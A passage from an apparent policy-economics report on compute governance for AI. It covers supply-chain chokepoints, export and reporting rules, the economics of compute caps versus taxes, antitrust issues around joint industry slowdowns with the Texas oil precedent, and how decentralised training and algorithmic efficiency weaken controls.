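Combining all these features in one model would be difficult. Goettler and Gordon allowed each company only one product because the calculations grew too large with more, while the World Gas Model can be much larger because its players choose their plans once. The installed stock of chips is the easiest feature to add first. Its equation has the same form as the one for gas in storage, so a modeller can add it to a mixed complementarity problem without changing how the problem is solved. The modelled seller would still have more power to commit to future sales than a real one, and a modeller could check the effect of this by solving a smaller version year by year, starting from the last.

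## What the models imply for governing AI through compute

Building a powerful AI system takes skilled people, data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these for governments to supervise, for four reasons. It is detectable because large data centres are hard to hide. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speed. And few companies supply it. Algorithms, by contrast, spread as soon as someone publishes them, and the US government failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

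A government could use these properties to see who is training large models, steer computing power towards projects it favours, or deny it to anyone who breaks the rules. Sastry and colleagues describe a dozen possible mechanisms and disagree about which would be desirable.

### Testing the four properties

Concentration helps a government regulate AI compute mainly because the stages of the supply chain are complements, so controlling one stage lets it limit the whole chain. Sellers within a stage are substitutes, so the government has to regulate nearly all of them to control that stage. One concentrated stage is therefore enough, even if the other stages have many sellers.

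Detection works only for the largest sites. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity of around 100 megawatts or more in 2023, few enough to keep on a list. But the American rule on rented computing power applies from about 570 H200s, which draw roughly 1 megawatt, too little to find in satellite photographs. Outsiders also can't see what the chips at a known site are doing. SiliconANGLE (2026) raised this problem in July about a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for rival powers to govern AI together. Inspectors can examine a nuclear enrichment plant, but model training is much less visible.

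A seller can exclude a customer most easily before the sale. Once sold, chips are diverted to barred buyers whenever those buyers will pay a premium larger than the cost of diversion, and chips already installed keep running even if the seller stops supplying more. A cloud provider can end a customer's access at any time, so exclusion is more reliable for rented chips than for chips sold abroad.

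Choosing the unit for a compute limit is harder than counting chips. Any limit written in one unit gives designers a reason to improve whatever the unit leaves out. In October 2022, for example, BIS limited exports of chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800 for China, with slower links but nearly the same processing speed as the H100, and sold it legally until BIS changed the rule a year later.

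### Which stage gives the most control

| Stage | Firms to supervise | What the supervisor can control | How soon it takes effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | How many advanced factories open | Years | Phones and computers lose chips too |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, for about 90% | How many accelerators reach the market | Months | Higher accelerator prices |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, for about 86% | Who buys accelerators | Weeks or months | Buyers move to other designers |
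| Cloud services | Three firms for about 61%, and many small ones | Who uses compute, and roughly for what | At once | Customers' privacy, and business lost to other countries |

Limiting advanced packaging would give a regulator the most control over the number of AI accelerators while involving the fewest firms. Accelerator designers use nearly all CoWoS packaging capacity but little advanced logic capacity, so a limit on packaging would hardly affect phone makers, unlike a limit on wafers. However, TSMC can't tell who will use a finished accelerator, and Taiwan's government would have to agree to the limit or give in to American pressure.

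Only cloud providers can distinguish one user from another. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that compute providers protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules. Banks and airlines already do similar work for governments. A provider's billing and hardware data would probably show whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the customer has used. They would not show what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a safety test, unless the provider could see the customer's code.

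Another difficulty is that Google, SpaceX and Meta run their own data centres, so they would be checking themselves when they use their own compute. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to compute that a firm supplies to itself. That makes sense, but a provider needs an outside auditor more when it reports on itself than when it reports on another company.

### What the law already requires

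| Stage | Instrument | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry and packaging | Checks on customers and the purpose of their chips | BIS rule of January 2025, for exports |
| Chip designer | Licences | Required for many exports, but not for ordinary sales inside the United States |
| Chip designer | Location checks on chips | No general legal duty; a bill that Congress may attach to the defence act would require tracking or monitoring of stock abroad |
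| Cloud | Licences when a data centre serves Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| Cloud | General identity checks on foreign customers | Proposed in January 2024; no final rule appears to have followed |
| AI developer | Reports on large training runs or serious incidents | Required in the EU and California; President Trump revoked the US federal duty in January 2025 |

Reporting rules use compute as a trigger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress build a federal framework on such state laws, including New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

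Almost all the rules for chip suppliers and cloud providers concern foreign customers, and the rules for domestic AI developers mostly require paperwork. No American law limits how much compute a domestic company may buy.

### A cap on compute

Suppose a government caps total sales and divides the quota equally among three sellers. They face demand *P* = 100 − *Q* and a cost of 20 per unit. Without the cap, they sell 60 units at a price of 40 and earn a combined profit of 1,200.

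| Cap | Price | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,200 | 200 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 90 | 700 | 50 | 750 |

A cap of 40 units gives the sellers the monopoly profit, and any cap between 20 and 60 leaves them no worse off than they would be without one. A cap also solves the usual cartel problem of members selling more than their share, because the government punishes those who do. If the sellers have already built 60 units of capacity at a cost of 15 per unit, they gain only from caps between 35 and 60.

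Buyers lose 1,000 from the cap of 40 and sellers gain 400, so the cap is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 600 of harm. Sellers gain even if it prevents none, so their support for a cap is not evidence that compute is dangerous unless the cap is below 20, which would cost them money.

A tax of about 27 per unit would also reduce sales to 40. The government would collect 1,067 and the sellers would keep 533, less than half of what they earn without a limit. A government can get the same reduction in compute with a tax or a cap, but the companies will lobby for the cap.

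The cap also has to cover newcomers. If the three firms are limited to a combined 40 units and a fourth firm with the same cost is not, the newcomer sells 20 and the price returns to 40. Buyers get 60 units, as they did before the cap, and the three original sellers together earn 800. They therefore have a financial motive, as well as a safety argument, for insisting that the cap apply to everyone.

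### Texas oil

Texas capped oil production in this way for four decades. After prospectors found the huge East Texas field in 1930, each landowner pumped as fast as possible, because oil belonged to whoever brought it to the surface. The price of crude fell from about a dollar a barrel to as little as ten cents. The state's Railroad Commission, which regulated oil, limited each well's output, and in August 1931 the governor sent troops to enforce a shutdown.

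The official purpose of the limits was to prevent waste, and pumping too fast does lower the pressure in a reservoir and leave oil in the ground. The limits also raised the price, and the Commission came to set them by how much refiners wanted to buy. By the early 1960s it let the larger wells produce less than a third of what they could, while small, expensive wells pumped freely.

Texas needed federal help to make its production limits work. Congress banned interstate shipments of oil produced above state limits in 1935, and from 1959 the federal government restricted imports, which would otherwise have undercut the price. The Commission stopped holding back output in 1972, when demand had caught up with capacity. A compute cap could be as well justified as the Texas limits and still become a way to support prices, particularly if the same agency sees both the safety evidence and the sellers'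 accounts.

### Limits that AI companies propose

American antitrust law treats limits imposed by a state differently from limits agreed between competitors. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court let California restrict raisin sales because the restriction was an act of the state. In 1978, it struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from bidding on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

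AI companies are now proposing limits that could fall on either side of that line. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies over an alleged agreement. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone and object only to a joint decision (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

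The Cournot model explains why the companies want a joint decision. If one of the three sellers cuts its output from 20 to 10 alone, the others expand to about 23 each. The first seller's profit falls from 400 to 233, each rival's rises to 544, and total output drops by only about 3 units. Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless each made cuts alone. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September.

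In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not say where the first limit would be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested tracking compute and energy use, which a supplier can check from outside. Measuring perplexity requires tests on the developer's own model.

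A limit on capability can raise companies' profits even though they could still sell as much as they liked of a permitted model. When the three sellers in the running example all switch to a better chip, each earns 460 instead of 400. Suppose the chip costs each of them 100 to develop. All three will develop it, because each then earns 360 after the development cost, while a firm that holds back as its rivals switch earns only 292. An agreement to stay with the old chip would leave each seller 40 better off and cost buyers about 270. If AI developers are in this position, an agreed limit could spare them an expensive race as well as making the world safer.

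Regulators have noticed the financial motive. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and antitrust exemptions (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports similar language from the administration.

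In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most of the antitrust experts opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to publish guidance or answer companies' requests quickly. One pointed out that the engineers' case may forbid courts from weighing safety against lost competition. The panel was small and the Chamber chose it, so the survey is better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

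Much safety cooperation raises none of these problems. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of antitrust cases deters joint safety tests and information sharing, and Lawfare has published proposals for legal safe harbours. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that agencies should ask whether a collaboration restricts output, coordinates prices, excludes rivals or suppresses innovation. Sharing test results does none of these. An agreed ceiling on capability deliberately suppresses some innovation, so it would be much safer legally if a government imposed it, as Texas did.

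### More suppliers or easier supervision

Competition policy normally tries to increase the number of sellers, which makes supervision harder. If each cloud has an independent 10 percent chance of failing to recognise a barred customer, a customer who tries them all is more likely to get through when there are more clouds.

| Sellers | Price | Buyers' surplus | Chance that a barred customer finds a seller |
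|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 800 | 10% |
| 3 | 40 | 1,800 | 27% |
| 6 | 31 | 2,351 | 47% |
| 12 | 26 | 2,727 | 72% |

Buyers gain 1,000 when the number of sellers rises from one to three, about 42 percent of the most they could gain from competition. They gain only 376 when it rises from six to twelve, and evasion becomes much easier. This favours having a few suppliers rather than one or many. Shared records would improve the trade-off between buyers' gains and evasion, because a customer turned away by one cloud provider could not simply try the next.

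Supervision can keep competitors out. A fourth seller would earn 256 in the example, so a yearly compliance cost of 300 would deter it, and the price would stay at 40 instead of falling to 36. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because the duties they propose would fall only on providers able to support very large AI workloads. Sastry and colleagues are more worried about the concentration of power and recommend excluding small-scale compute from governance.

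The conflict is less severe than it appears, because a supervisor needs only one concentrated stage. Governments could encourage more chip designers, memory makers and clouds while monitoring packaging. But the packaging firm could then raise its price, and the supervisor would have a reason to tolerate that, since it needs packaging to stay concentrated.

Governments can also make compute cheaper through subsidies. Beijing's city government, for example, offers 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) to companies that provide large AI models. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one company that owns a general AI model and two competing firms that pay to adapt it with their own data. In this model, compute subsidies benefit consumers only when compute or data preparation is cheap. Policies that promote price competition between the two firms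 help only when those costs are high. Lower prices reduce what each firm earns from a better product, so the firms adapt their models less and quality falls. Policies that promote competition on quality always help consumers.

As compute gets cheaper, subsidies could therefore become more useful and price-competition policies less so. This result is theoretical and uses no estimated costs, so it can't show which side of the threshold the market is on today. It also leaves out shortages. In the running example, if factories are full at 60 units, a subsidy of 10 per unit raises the price by 10, and the sellers keep the whole subsidy. With spare capacity, the three sellers would expand output and buyers would receive 7.5 of the 10.

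### How quickly the leverage fades

Compute governance relies on large training runs taking place at a few large sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways this could change. In distributed training, one company coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, volunteers or small firms pool their chips over the internet with nobody in charge. New methods have cut the communication needed between sites by a factor of up to 500. The decentralised training run for INTELLECT-1 synchronised computers on different continents only once every 38 minutes.

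Distributed training does little harm to supervision if the company is known and keeps its records, but it makes it easier to split a run to avoid a threshold. A developer could divide a run of 10²⁶ operations among four cloud providers, each of which would see only a quarter of it and have no reason to report it. The providers would have to share information to detect the split. Decentralised training is a more serious problem because there may be no operator to question and no central way to stop the run. Models trained this way have so far been small, at around 10 billion parameters, and perform worse than others of the same size. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, since they can adopt the same methods and still have far more chips.

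More efficient algorithms are a faster threat to compute controls. Epoch AI estimated in 2024, using data up to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. If that continued and computing power kept getting 29 percent cheaper each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $16 million in three years, or anywhere from $2 million to $60 million across the range. At the eight-month rate, better algorithms would offset a cap that cut compute from 60 units to 40 in less than five months. Higher prices under the cap would also give developers more reason to economise on compute.

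Substitute suppliers are slower to appear. Even Epoch AI's optimistic forecast has Huawei producing less in 2030 than Nvidia does now. Control over who can train the largest models could therefore last until the end of the decade, while control over any particular capability may last only two or three years. Using the supply chain as a threat would shorten both periods by encouraging other countries to build their own supply chains.

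A regulator could respond by lowering its thresholds. To keep covering models of the same capability, it would have to cut a threshold by about 65 percent every year, which would bring 10²⁶ operations down to roughly 4 × 10²⁴ after three years. Each cut would cover more developers and smaller clouds, exposing them to the compliance costs and loss of privacy that Sastry and colleagues hoped to confine to industrial-scale computing.
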